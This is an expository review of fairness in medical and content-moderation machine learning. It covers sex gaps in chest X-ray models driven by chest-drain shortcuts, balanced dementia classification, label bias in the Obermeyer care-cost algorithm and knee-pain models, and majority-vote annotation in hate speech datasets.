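Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested the breast tissue explanation on the NIH and CheXpert images. They used one image per patient so that people with dozens of scans did not dominate. The models recognised pneumothorax better in men in the NIH data, whatever the mix of men and women in training, but better in women in CheXpert. This reversal counts against the breast tissue explanation, because a fixed anatomical difference should favour the same sex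 at both hospitals.

The researchers also cropped out the bottom two fifths of every image, which removed the breasts. Accuracy fell slightly for both sexes, and the gap between them remained. Something other than breast tissue can therefore produce a gap, though breast tissue may still affect accuracy in the lower lungs, which the crop also removed.

For pneumothorax, chest drains seem to explain much of the problem. Doctors usually treat the condition with a drain, a plastic tube that is visible on the X-ray, and models learn to use the tube as a sign of pneumothorax. This is called shortcut learning. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, found that the models predicted pneumothorax with more confidence when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had the condition.

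The share of patients with drains differed by sex. Among NIH patients with pneumothorax, 49.5% of men and 42.8% of women had a drain, so a model relying on drains would detect the condition in a larger share of men. In CheXpert, drains were about equally common in men and women with pneumothorax. Among patients without it, however, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain, so relying on drains would cause more false alarms in men. These differences fit the reversal that Weng and colleagues had found. When Olesen and colleagues balanced the CheXpert test set so that drains were equally common in men and women, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

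The groups also differed in their other illnesses, which could explain part of the gap, and some of the people who labelled the drains were not radiologists. The finding also does not explain the gap for pleural thickening. Still, it weakens the case that pneumothorax is inherently harder to see in women. Adding more X-rays of women from the same hospitals would not remove the shortcut, because the drains would be in those images too. A model that relies on drains is also least useful for patients who have not yet had treatment.

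### Equal numbers in a study of dementia

In *Advancing fair and explainable machine learning for neuroimaging dementia pattern classification*, Ho, Charisis and colleagues (2026) balanced their data more strictly. They selected 142 healthy people and 142 people with dementia from each of three US groups: White, Black and Hispanic. The number of Hispanic participants with dementia limited the size of each group, so the balanced set included only 852 of the 6,676 people available. They matched the groups by age and sex and adjusted for differences between scanning sites. They then trained XGBoost, the method from the credit study, to recognise dementia from the volumes of 144 brain regions.

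The false negative rate was 16.2 percentage points higher for Black participants than for White participants, and 13.0 points higher for Hispanic participants. A model trained only on White participants had gaps of 14.7 and 14.9 points, so including each group in equal numbers hardly helped. Exactly half of each group had the outcome, so different outcome rates can't explain these gaps, whereas different graduation rates could explain some of the gaps in the college study.

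Ho and colleagues reduced the gaps with a training method they call RegAlign. It looks for the model that minimises

L = L_S + τL_T + λ[(μ_T1 − μ_S1)² + (μ_T0 − μ_S0)²]

L_S is the error in the main training group, with difficult cases weighted more heavily. L_T is the error on a small number of labelled examples from the group on which the model performs poorly, with missed dementia cases weighted more heavily. In the last term, μ_S1 and μ_T1 are the average predicted probabilities of dementia for people with dementia in the two groups, and μ_S0 and μ_T0 are the averages for people without it. This term is smallest when the model is equally confident about both groups. The constants τ and λ set the weights of the second and third terms.

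The table compares the two methods when the training data included all three groups. It comes from a separate set of results, in which the initial gaps were slightly larger. The White row and the last two columns follow from the published averages and gaps.

| Group | Dementia missed, ordinary training | Dementia missed, RegAlign | Healthy people flagged, ordinary training | Healthy people flagged, RegAlign |
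|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11.5% | 10.3% | 18.7% | 19.7% |
| Black | 30.0% | 14.7% | 14.1% | 12.5% |
| Hispanic | 25.9% | 11.1% | 18.8% | 13.3% |

The model trained in the ordinary way missed a higher proportion of Black participants with dementia than of White participants with dementia, but it also wrongly flagged a lower proportion of healthy Black participants. A lower threshold for Black participants would therefore have closed part of the gap in missed cases, but not all of it, because the two error rates added up to 44% for Black participants and 30% for White participants.

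RegAlign reduced both kinds of error for Black and Hispanic participants while using the same brain measurements, so most of the original gap was avoidable. Ordinary training had failed to find a good rule for these groups, even though they supplied two thirds of the data. One reason may be that the best rule differs between groups. A model trained only on Hispanic participants had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for people with and without dementia) of 83.5% for that group, compared with 77.7% for the model trained on everyone. The volume of one region near the hippocampus helped predict dementia in White and Hispanic participants but hardly at all in Black participants.

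However, each test used only 170 people, including about 28 with dementia from each group, and the 100 runs drew on the same participants. The groups were also not matched on education. In the full research collections, Hispanic people with dementia averaged about 12 years of schooling, compared with nearly 16 for White people with dementia. Some of the apparent racial or ethnic difference could reflect education, or how early people reached a specialist.

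### When a group's share of the data matters

The strongest evidence that representation matters comes from anomaly detection models, which train only on images of healthy people and score each new image by how unusual it looks. In *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024) trained 1,560 of these models on three chest X-ray datasets. The models' performance on a group rose almost in a straight line with that group's share of the training data. The correlation was 0.98 for sex, 0.97 for age and 0.68 for race. Using only the results at 0% and 100%, the researchers could predict performance for any mix to within about 0.006 on average, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

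A model of this kind is trained without labels that show which differences are harmless. If few of its training images are of women, it treats an ordinary female chest as unusual and raises a false alarm. To capture this effect, performance was measured with a version of the AUC that counts true positives across all patients but false positives only within the group, because a clinic would normally use one threshold for everyone. When Meissen and colleagues calculated an ordinary AUC within each group, the pattern disappeared, and adding images of men or older people did not improve the results for those groups. A larger share of the data therefore reduced a group's false alarms but did not make the model better at distinguishing sick people in that group from healthy ones.

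Training on equal shares of men and women again produced unequal performance. In the NIH data, the balanced models scored 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women. The fairest mix was 70% women in CheXpert, 80% in a third dataset, MIMIC, and 100% in the NIH data. In models trained on a mix that approximated the patient population of the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC, the gap between men and women was 0.042 among young patients and 0.085 among old ones. A test that compared only men with women would therefore have understated the disadvantage of older women.

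Other experiments found little or no benefit from increasing a group's share of the data. Petersen, Feragen and colleagues varied the share of women in a set of 379 brain scans used to detect Alzheimer's disease (*Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, 2022). A simple model with four inputs (age and three brain volumes) performed about the same whatever the mix, and was more accurate overall than a neural network that used the whole scan. The neural network improved slightly for both men and women as the share of women rose, although only three of the eight trends were statistically significant. The researchers suggest that women's scans may be more useful examples because the disease often progresses faster in women after a diagnosis is suspected.

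Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, in *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data of seven datasets. In the NIH X-rays, the share of true cases found differed between the sexes by 1 percentage point with the full data, 3 points after they removed 80% of the group and 6 points after they removed all of it. Changing a fifth of the group's positive labels to negative did more damage, raising the gap to 9 points.

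These results seem to contradict those of Larrazabal and colleagues, who used the same X-rays but measured how well a model ranked patients within each sex. Ceccon and colleagues instead measured the gap between the sexes in the share of cases found, which can stay small if accuracy falls for both. This dataset is also so large that a fifth of the women's images is still thousands of examples. A model trained on a national survey with 200 people from a minority would have far fewer examples of that group to learn from.

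### How differently the model sees the groups

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to predict which result a developer will get. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, its internal representation, before making a prediction. If these lists are similar for two groups, examples from one group are enough to train the model for both. If the lists differ, the model needs examples from both groups.

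One example is a network that sorts red and green handwritten digits into odd and even. It classified green digits about equally well however few it had trained on, because colour doesn't affect whether a digit is odd or even. But its accuracy on digits above five fell sharply when the training data contained few of them.

For models that share the same internal representation, Alloula and colleagues prove a limit on how much the training mix can matter:

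change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

Here ε is the largest difference between the two groups' representations among people with the same label, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If ε is 0.03 and overall accuracy stays the same, a different mix of training data can change a group's accuracy by at most 6 percentage points. When ε is large, the limit allows almost any result, so the proof is of little use for groups whose representations differ greatly. The evidence for those groups is a correlation across X-rays, skin images and online comments, where groups with more distinct representations were more sensitive to their share of the data. A group's scarcity in the original data or low initial accuracy did not reliably predict whether it would benefit from a larger share.

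The researchers then adapted two large radiology models, each already trained on more than a million images. Balancing the new training data by the angle of the X-ray or the imaging procedure raised average accuracy within groups by two to three percentage points. Balancing by gender or race had little effect. However, they did not retrain these models in full, and in their other experiments the mix of training data had up to ten times as much effect when they trained the whole model. This may be why Larrazabal and colleagues, who trained the entire network, found that sex had a larger effect.

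A group's share thus matters most when the group is nearly absent and its data differ from other groups' in ways connected with the disease. For example, the Framingham Heart Study began in the United States in 1948 with almost only White participants. Its formula for heart disease risk was inaccurate for other groups, and researchers largely solved the problem by re-estimating the formula on diverse data. Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024) recount this history in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, but in their own experiments, training sets closer to the make-up of the population often produced less fair models, and over-sampling an underrepresented group could increase the bias against it.

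### Equal accuracy by levelling down

A developer who cannot close a gap in accuracy with more data might require the model to be equally accurate for everyone. Suppose the best possible model detects a disease in 90% of the men who have it and 80% of the women who have it, with the same rate of false alarms. The developer can lower the threshold for women, which detects more cases but also causes more false alarms. If the extra false alarms are unacceptable, the developer can meet the requirement only by making the model worse for men. Out of every 1,000 men with the disease, 100 more would go undiagnosed, with no benefit to women.

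This is called levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that it happens because common fairness measures require two numbers to be equal without requiring either to be high. The solution that loses the least overall accuracy usually raises the share of cases found in the worse-served group and lowers it in the better-served one.

*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, 2022) compared nine methods on MIMIC and CheXpert. The methods that achieved equal performance across groups did so by making it worse for every group. Methods designed to maximise accuracy for the worst-served group did no better than simply balancing the data, which remains a sensible first step even though it often leaves a gap. RegAlign avoided this levelling down in the dementia study, since its errors for White participants hardly changed.

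### Taking another measurement

When the task is harder for one group, Petersen and colleagues recommend measuring something else about its members. In the earlier example, noisier images limited the AUC to 0.83 for women, compared with 0.92 for men. If each woman had a second image with independent noise, averaging the two would reduce the standard deviation of the noise from 1.5 to 1.06 and raise the best possible AUC for women to 0.91, while the men's would stay at 0.92. The second image would have to come from a different angle or type of scan, because a repeat of the first would contain the same shadow.

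Extra tests cost money, and some expose patients to more radiation, so Petersen and colleagues suggest using algorithms to choose the patients who would benefit most. Finding the right measurement takes medical knowledge, and the measurement helps only if missing information caused the gap. If the gap arose because the model relies on a shortcut, such as the presence of a chest drain, developers need to stop it from doing so.

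### Testing whether representation is the cause

Vethman, Bouwman and Veenman (2025), in *Can Improved Data Representation Support AI for Health Equity?*, offer a way to check whether a gap depends on representation before anyone pays for more data. Their "representation association plot" takes four steps, shown here for women and men:

1. Remove records from the larger group at random until both groups have the same number of people with the disease and the same number without it.
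2. Divide the data into several equal parts. Use each part once for testing and the others for training.
3. Build training sets with 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100% women, keeping the total size and the share of people with the disease constant.
4. Test each model separately on women, on men and on a mix that matches the original data.

One plot shows accuracy for women and men against the share of women in the training data. If the line for women rises, training on a larger share of women improves accuracy for them. If both lines are flat but far apart, the gap has another cause. A second plot shows a simulation of how the gap would change if researchers added more data from one group.

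Vethman and colleagues applied both plots to models that detect diabetes and cardiovascular disease early, using data from Lifelines, a large Dutch health study. Better representation of age groups might reduce the gaps between them, but the gaps by sex and by education appeared unrelated to representation.

The method works best for large groups. If a survey of 10,000 people included 200 minority members and four-fifths of the data were used for training, each training set could include only 160 people, because the sets must be the same size and one consists entirely of minority members. A flat line might then mean only that 160 people are too few for the model to learn much about anyone. Like other tests that rely on recorded diagnoses, the plot also doesn't show gaps caused by faulty labels.

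## Health needs labelled by cost and by radiologists

Two US studies looked for faults in the labels by comparing different labels for the same patients. One examined a score that predicted the cost of each patient's care, which hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The other used knee X-rays to predict the pain patients reported instead of the damage radiologists saw. In both studies, changing the label greatly increased the number of Black patients who appeared to need treatment, without adding anyone to the data.

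### A score that predicts spending

Many US hospitals and insurers run care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so commercial algorithms help to choose the patients. The industry estimates that it applies such algorithms to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The study drew on the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients at a large academic hospital.

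The algorithm predicts a patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs. It does not use race. The hospital treated this prediction as a measure of need. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

Spending on patients depends on both how sick they are and whether they get treated. Cost is a tempting proxy for health needs because sicker people generally use more care and insurers already record what they pay. But some patients lack transport or can't leave work or children to see a doctor. Doctors may also treat Black patients differently, and Black patients trust the health system less on average. In a randomised trial cited in the study, Black patients accepted more preventive care when they saw a Black doctor.

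Black patients in the sample had 58% more chronic illnesses than White patients on average (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540 a year). Among patients with the same number of illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists and higher for emergency visits and dialysis.

### Patients with equal scores

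Suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of spending a year for a White patient and $1,500 for a Black patient. A model that predicts spending perfectly will give the same score, $6,000, to a White patient with three illnesses and a Black patient with four.

The real scores followed this pattern. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more severe anaemia than White patients with the same scores. Yet their later costs were similar, averaging $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients in the top 5% of scores. The algorithm was therefore predicting costs, as its developers had trained it to do.

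To estimate how many Black patients the programme was missing, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A new model is unlikely to produce a change this large, because the simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the algorithm was meant to predict.

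### Changing only the label

A more realistic experiment compared three models trained on the same patients and inputs but with different labels. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
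| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The patients selected this way accounted for less of the total spending, which matters if the programme exists to save money. But care management saves money mostly by preventing emergencies, so even a hospital concerned only with its budget might prefer to predict avoidable costs. Predicting those costs also raised the Black share substantially.

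The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 people with commercial insurance. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the sample and the inputs but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

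People with commercial insurance are not a representative sample of the country. Still, the bias arose despite data on millions of them, and changing the label removed most of the bias using the same data.

### What the doctors corrected

Doctors who considered patients for the programme saw information from their medical records and insurance claims, so they could have noticed that some patients were sicker than their scores suggested. The programme enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of the enrolled patients were Black.

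Obermeyer and colleagues compared the doctors' choices with simulated ways of choosing the same number of patients at each level of the score. Choosing at random would have produced a group that was 18.3% Black, so the doctors' choices made little or no difference to the racial mix. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 26.9%. If the difference between the doctors' choices and random selection was not just chance, the doctors closed about a tenth of the gap between those two figures.

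The patients who enrolled were also no sicker overall than randomly chosen patients would have been. They accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.4% for patients chosen at random and 6.4% for patients chosen based on predicted health.

These figures may underestimate the doctors, because enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended and whether they lived in a nursing home. The hospital did not ask doctors to review patients below the 55th percentile, so a sick person with a lower score could go unnoticed. Studies of child welfare and hiring give more direct evidence of how people respond to a model's advice.

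### Why an ordinary test misses the problem

In the example above, the model correctly predicts that both patients will cost $6,000, so testing it against recorded costs reveals no error. The difference in their health appears only if someone counts their illnesses.

More generally, suppose the recorded label for a person in group g is their true need plus a systematic error b_g. With enough data, a good model learns to predict the recorded label, including the error:

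average prediction = average true need + b_g

Testing the model against the recorded labels does not reveal the labelling error b_g, because the predictions and the labels both include it and it cancels out. The model's predictions still differ from true need by b_g on average. A larger or more balanced sample does not change b_g.

The care algorithm passed a fairness check of whether a given score meant the same future cost for Black and White patients. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out that an algorithm can satisfy group fairness criteria like this one and still predict the wrong thing. It proposes testing whether an algorithm predicts what its designers intended, and says that a failure calls for rethinking the problem even if the algorithm passes its fairness checks.

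Researchers can expose the fault by comparing another outcome between groups of patients with the same score, provided that outcome's errors have a different source. Blood sugar is useful for this because a laboratory result does not depend on what an insurer paid. The check also needs far fewer records than training a model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared the three labels in the table above using a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, and reported that this was enough to identify the least biased label.

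### When more information makes predictions worse

Developers often give a model every input they have, on the assumption that useless ones will do no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that this can fail when the label is a proxy. They compare the best prediction of the proxy from a basic set of inputs with the best prediction from those inputs plus some extra ones. Measured against true need, adding the extra inputs changes the average squared error by:

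V − 2C

V is the variance that the extra inputs add to the predictions among people with the same basic inputs. C is the covariance between the predictions and true need among those people. If the label is true need, C equals V, so the error falls by V. If the extra inputs change predicted cost in ways unrelated to need, C is zero and the error rises by V. Past spending can have this effect because, among equally sick people, it partly reflects who has had better access to care.

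Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital's data, which the original researchers had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future cost, one on 150 inputs and the other on 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size they tried, the model with fewer inputs found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it selected more Black patients.

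### Knee X-rays labelled with pain

Radiologists' judgements can also be an incomplete label. Black patients with osteoarthritis, which gradually damages the joints, report more knee pain than White patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. Some of the extra pain could come from causes outside the knee, such as stress. But the usual measure of severity, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, might also miss some of the damage. This 0-to-4 scale was developed decades ago in White British populations.

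Two of the researchers who examined the care algorithm joined three others to investigate this in 2021. They used X-rays and pain questionnaires from 4,172 US patients who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Patients scored their pain in each knee from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. The researchers trained a neural network on X-rays from 2,877 patients and tested it on the other 1,295. Training minimised:

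(reported pain − predicted pain)² + λ × (sum of squared errors on 19 features graded by radiologists)

The second term steered the network towards medically meaningful features, and λ set the term's weight. The network therefore also learned from the radiologists' grades, but its main label was pain. Its only input was the image, and the researchers chose the final design by how well it predicted pain.

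To measure how much of the gap each measure of severity explained, they fitted a regression:

pain score = a + b × severity + d × group

Here d is the difference in pain that remains between the groups when severity is the same. The table shows the size of d in points on the pain scale.

| Groups compared | Gap before adjustment | After adjusting for radiologists' grade | After adjusting for model's prediction | Explained by grade | Explained by model |
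|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

The X-rays thus contained signs of pain that the grade did not capture, and these signs were more common in Black patients. Doctors did not design the grade to explain pain, and it has other uses, but a model that reproduced it perfectly would explain only 9% of the racial gap in pain.

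A model trained to predict the radiologists' grade would have scored higher on an ordinary test than one trained to predict pain. The researchers trained a network to predict the grade as a check on their software, and it achieved an R-squared of 0.87. The pain model's R-squared was only 0.16, because knee pain varies for many reasons that an X-ray cannot show. The grade itself predicted pain less well, with an R-squared of 0.10.

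The choice of measure could affect who gets a knee replacement. The researchers simulated a rule that made knees eligible if they had both severe pain and severe damage. Among Black patients' knees, 11% qualified under the radiologists' grade and 22% under the model's prediction, although the total number of knees classified as severely damaged stayed the same. The researchers did not observe surgeons' decisions or test whether the additional patients would benefit from an operation.

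### Training on less diverse patients

The researchers also tested whether the mix of patients in the training data mattered. They trained one model without any Black patients and compared it with five trained on diverse samples of the same size. The model trained without Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the radiologists' grade did. The models trained on diverse samples explained 4.9 times as much on average, and they also predicted pain more accurately. Removing all the lower-income patients, or all those without a college degree, had similar effects.

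The radiologists' grade explained 9% of the racial gap, the pain model trained without Black patients about 21%, and the models trained on diverse data about 45%. Changing the label therefore helped even without Black patients in the training data, and including them roughly doubled the share explained. Adding Black patients would have helped much less if the network had learned only to copy the radiologists' grades, because even a perfect copy could explain no more than 9%.

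### Pain, illness and true need

Reported pain can be biased too. Stress, depression and past treatment affect how much pain people feel, and people may use the same scale differently. If Black patients reported more pain for reasons unrelated to their knees, a model trained on their answers might learn to recognise race from the X-ray and predict more pain on that basis alone. Testing the model against more self-reported pain would not reveal the mistake.

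The researchers checked for this problem and found that their model predicted pain better than the grade did within every racial, income and education group they studied. Its predictions remained strongly related to pain after they adjusted for race, income and education. The experiment without Black patients is stronger evidence, because that model could not have learned that Black patients report more pain, yet it still explained more than twice as much of the racial gap as the grade did. Some of the additional benefit from diverse training data could still come from recognising race. The researchers also could not identify which features of the knee the model used.

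Among knees with the same initial grade, those for which the model predicted more pain also tended to have worse grades later. The effect was small, but radiologists assigned the later grades without relying on patients' reports, so differences in how patients describe pain are unlikely to explain it.

Illness is also hard to measure. The care study's alternative to cost was the number of active chronic conditions in a patient's records, which can miss illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis caused by poor care and barriers to access among the common sources of biased labels. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* adds that diagnoses can reflect a clinician's judgement or limited resources instead of standard criteria. If Black patients' illnesses were more often undiagnosed,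 the care study underestimated the gap in health. The laboratory results suggest that the gap is not just an artefact of diagnosis, but they too exist only for people who had tests.

Even a perfect count of illnesses would not show which patients a care programme would help most. Hospitals assume that it will be the sickest, but some of them may be too ill for extra appointments to help much. Measuring the benefit would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme, ideally in a randomised trial.

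True need can't be fully observed, so the most convincing evidence comes from several imperfect measures with different faults. In the care study, recorded illnesses, blood pressure and blood sugar all showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same scores. When a better measure of the outcome is expensive to collect, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a small part of the population and using it to choose the model's inputs. When nobody can measure the true outcome, as with crimes that never lead to an arrest, they suggest simulating it under a range of assumptions to see whether the conclusions hold.

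### What has changed since 2019

The industry as a whole was slow to change despite the manufacturer's early cooperation. In his written testimony to a US Senate committee, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) said that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use, and that many developers still described predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". He added that the problem affects poorer, rural and less-educated patients as well as Black patients, since all of them may receive less care than they need.

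He proposed that public health programmes pay for an algorithm only if its developer states exactly what it predicts. An evaluator would then check the algorithm's accuracy on independent data, both overall and within protected groups. The evaluator would not need access to the algorithm's inner workings, so companies could keep their trade secrets.

In his House testimony the following year, *Testimony Before the Committee on Oversight & Government Reform*, Obermeyer (2025) urged the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical AI, to adopt a similar test. He wanted the test to use new data that represent the whole population, including people who live far from the academic medical centres where developers train most current tools. He cited reviews finding that many FDA-authorised AI devices relied on small datasets from a single site and came with limited information on bias.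 Obermeyer has a business interest in such evaluations because he co-founded Dandelion Health, which provides data for them.

Representative test data would help find many of the problems in the earlier cases, such as errors affecting people missing from the training data. But the care algorithm would pass if its developer said it predicted cost and the evaluator tested only that. Someone would still have to ask whether cost is the right basis for choosing patients.

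In June 2026 Obermeyer discussed the industry's progress in *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast episode from KFF, a US health policy organisation. That November, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues published a new audit of the original algorithm's scores, using the synthetic data, in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026). They converted each score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and sorted patients into groups with similar medical histories.

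On average, the converted scores predicted 1.35 conditions per patient, close to the 1.36 in the records. But they predicted 0.78 too few for the sickest third of patients and too many for everyone else. About 49% of Black patients were in that third, compared with 33% of White patients, and within it the scores underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'.

Modenesi and colleagues then trained one model to predict cost and another to predict the number of health conditions, and converted both predictions to the same scale. Across all patients, predicting conditions instead of cost made the racial gap 0.47 conditions smaller, though a gap of 0.13 remained. The cost model also overestimated women's illnesses relative to men's by 0.73 conditions. Predicting conditions removed this difference, which a check by race alone would have missed.

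These results come from synthetic records, so they cannot show how products now on sale perform. The audit also tested the health-label model against recorded conditions, the same measure used to train it. If doctors had missed some patients' illnesses, those illnesses would be absent from both the training labels and the test.

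## Hate speech labels decided by majority vote

Social media platforms use AI models to find hate speech and other abuse. The models learn from posts labelled by annotators, who often disagree, so developers usually keep the label most of them chose. In the care study, blood sugar helped to show that cost was a misleading label, but no laboratory test can settle whether a joke is hateful. Even if a developer recruited annotators who matched the national population exactly, the final labels could still leave out what a minority of them noticed.

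### From guidelines to a single label

The wording of the guidelines that define labels affects how annotators answer. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, asked crowdworkers about tweets in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. About 27% of answers were "yes" when workers were asked whether a tweet offended them, and 43% when they were asked whether it could offend anyone. Guidelines can also force annotators to choose one label when two apply. If a post dehumanises women and contains a slur, most annotators choose whichever label is easier to identify, according to Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard's *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024).

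Next, the project recruits annotators, often through websites that pay people for small tasks. Few projects report who these people are. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) cites a review of 63 datasets of offensive language, only 12 of which included detailed information about the annotators.

Each message goes to only a few annotators, often three to five, so the people who label it usually don't match the population even if the whole pool does. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) point out in *Who and What?* that many messages will reach only annotators from majority groups.

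Many projects then remove annotators who seem careless. Some check attention or time spent on the task, but it is also common to judge people by their labels, for instance by how often they agree with others. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three such label-based methods on subjective tasks and found that they can remove people with minority opinions and keep spammers. Spammers often label less randomly than honest annotators, and most are hard to tell apart from good annotators.

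Finally, the project combines the remaining answers, usually by majority vote, although some projects ask an expert to settle disputes. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) points out that keeping every individual answer does not solve the problem alone, because ordinary training still favours the largest group of annotators.

### The arithmetic of a panel of five

Suppose a group makes up 12% of a representative annotator pool and only its members recognise a certain insult. If a project draws five annotators at random, the chance that at least three belong to the group is:

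10 × 0.12³ × 0.88² + 5 × 0.12⁴ × 0.88 + 0.12⁵ = 0.014

The panel will therefore mark the message as an insult about 1.4% of the time. About 53% of panels include nobody from the group, and in another 46% the other annotators outvote the members. Larger panels do worse, and one with 11 annotators would mark the insult only 0.08% of the time. Even if the group supplied half of the annotators in the pool, panels would mark the insult only half the time.

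Developers like majority voting because it removes rare mistakes. By the same formula, if each annotator accidentally flags a harmless message 5% of the time, a majority of five will do so only 0.12% of the time. But the vote also removes knowledge that few annotators have, for the same reason.

A majority can also flag something that a minority knows to be harmless, such as a friendly phrase in its own dialect. The table shows how often a panel of five would flag three kinds of message, depending on how many votes a flag requires.

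| Votes needed to flag | Insult that only the 12% recognise | Harmless message, 5% accidental flags | Harmless phrase that only the 12% understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 1.4% | 0.1% | 98.6% |
| Two of five | 11% | 2.3% | 99.9% |
| One of five | 47% | 23% | almost 100% |

Requiring fewer votes catches more of the insults, but it also flags more harmless messages and does not correct the label on the dialect phrase. Changing the number of votes required cannot fix both problems, because a vote count does not show who cast the votes.

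In the original example, only about 14 of 1,000 training messages with the insult would be labelled as insulting, and a model would learn to let such messages through. If similar panels labelled the test data, the model would appear to be right about 98.6% of these messages. Real disagreements are rarely this clear-cut. If 90% of the group and 20% of everyone else recognised the insult, 28% of the whole pool would, and a panel of five would mark it by majority vote 14% of the time, which is still too seldom for a model to learn from.

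### Tweets in African American English

The best-known evidence that such labels cause harm concerns harmless messages that annotators flag. Sap and colleagues examined two datasets of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled, and estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. In both, tweets that resembled African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive", with correlations of 0.42 and 0.35.

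They then trained a neural network on each dataset. Among tweets that annotators had labelled inoffensive, the first network flagged 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English typical of White Americans. The second flagged 26% and 4.5% respectively as abusive. Yet the first network was more accurate overall for African American English (94%) than for English typical of White Americans (88%), probably because annotators had called most of the African American English tweets offensive, so a network that did the same usually matched their labels. The false positive rates may also be too low, because if annotators had mislabelled a harmless tweet as offensive, the network's flag on it counted as correct.

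When Sap and colleagues applied the first network to tweets from people who had reported their own race, it was 1.5 times as likely to classify a tweet as offensive if the author was African American rather than White. This comparison does not depend on the annotators' labels for those tweets, but it assumes that neither group's tweets are more offensive on average. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found the same pattern in all of them.

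An experiment suggests that lack of knowledge was part of the cause. Sap and colleagues collected five answers for each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers in each condition. Some workers saw only the tweet, some also learned its likely dialect, and some were encouraged to consider the author's likely race. Workers said that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 43% of answers when they saw only the tweet, 33% when they learned the dialect, and 30% when they were encouraged to consider race. However, the workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and because 75% of them were White, we can't tell how Black readers would have judged the tweets.

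Knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a later study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. An annotator pool that matches the population in age, sex and race will include people with such beliefs, and checking its demographics won't show how many.

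### Annotators who match the US population

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz, 2021) measured how well the majority label matched each annotator's own answers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For labels of disgust in short texts, kappa was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 annotators. In a different dataset, in which 1,481 people had judged whether texts were positive or negative, average agreement with the majority label was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators.

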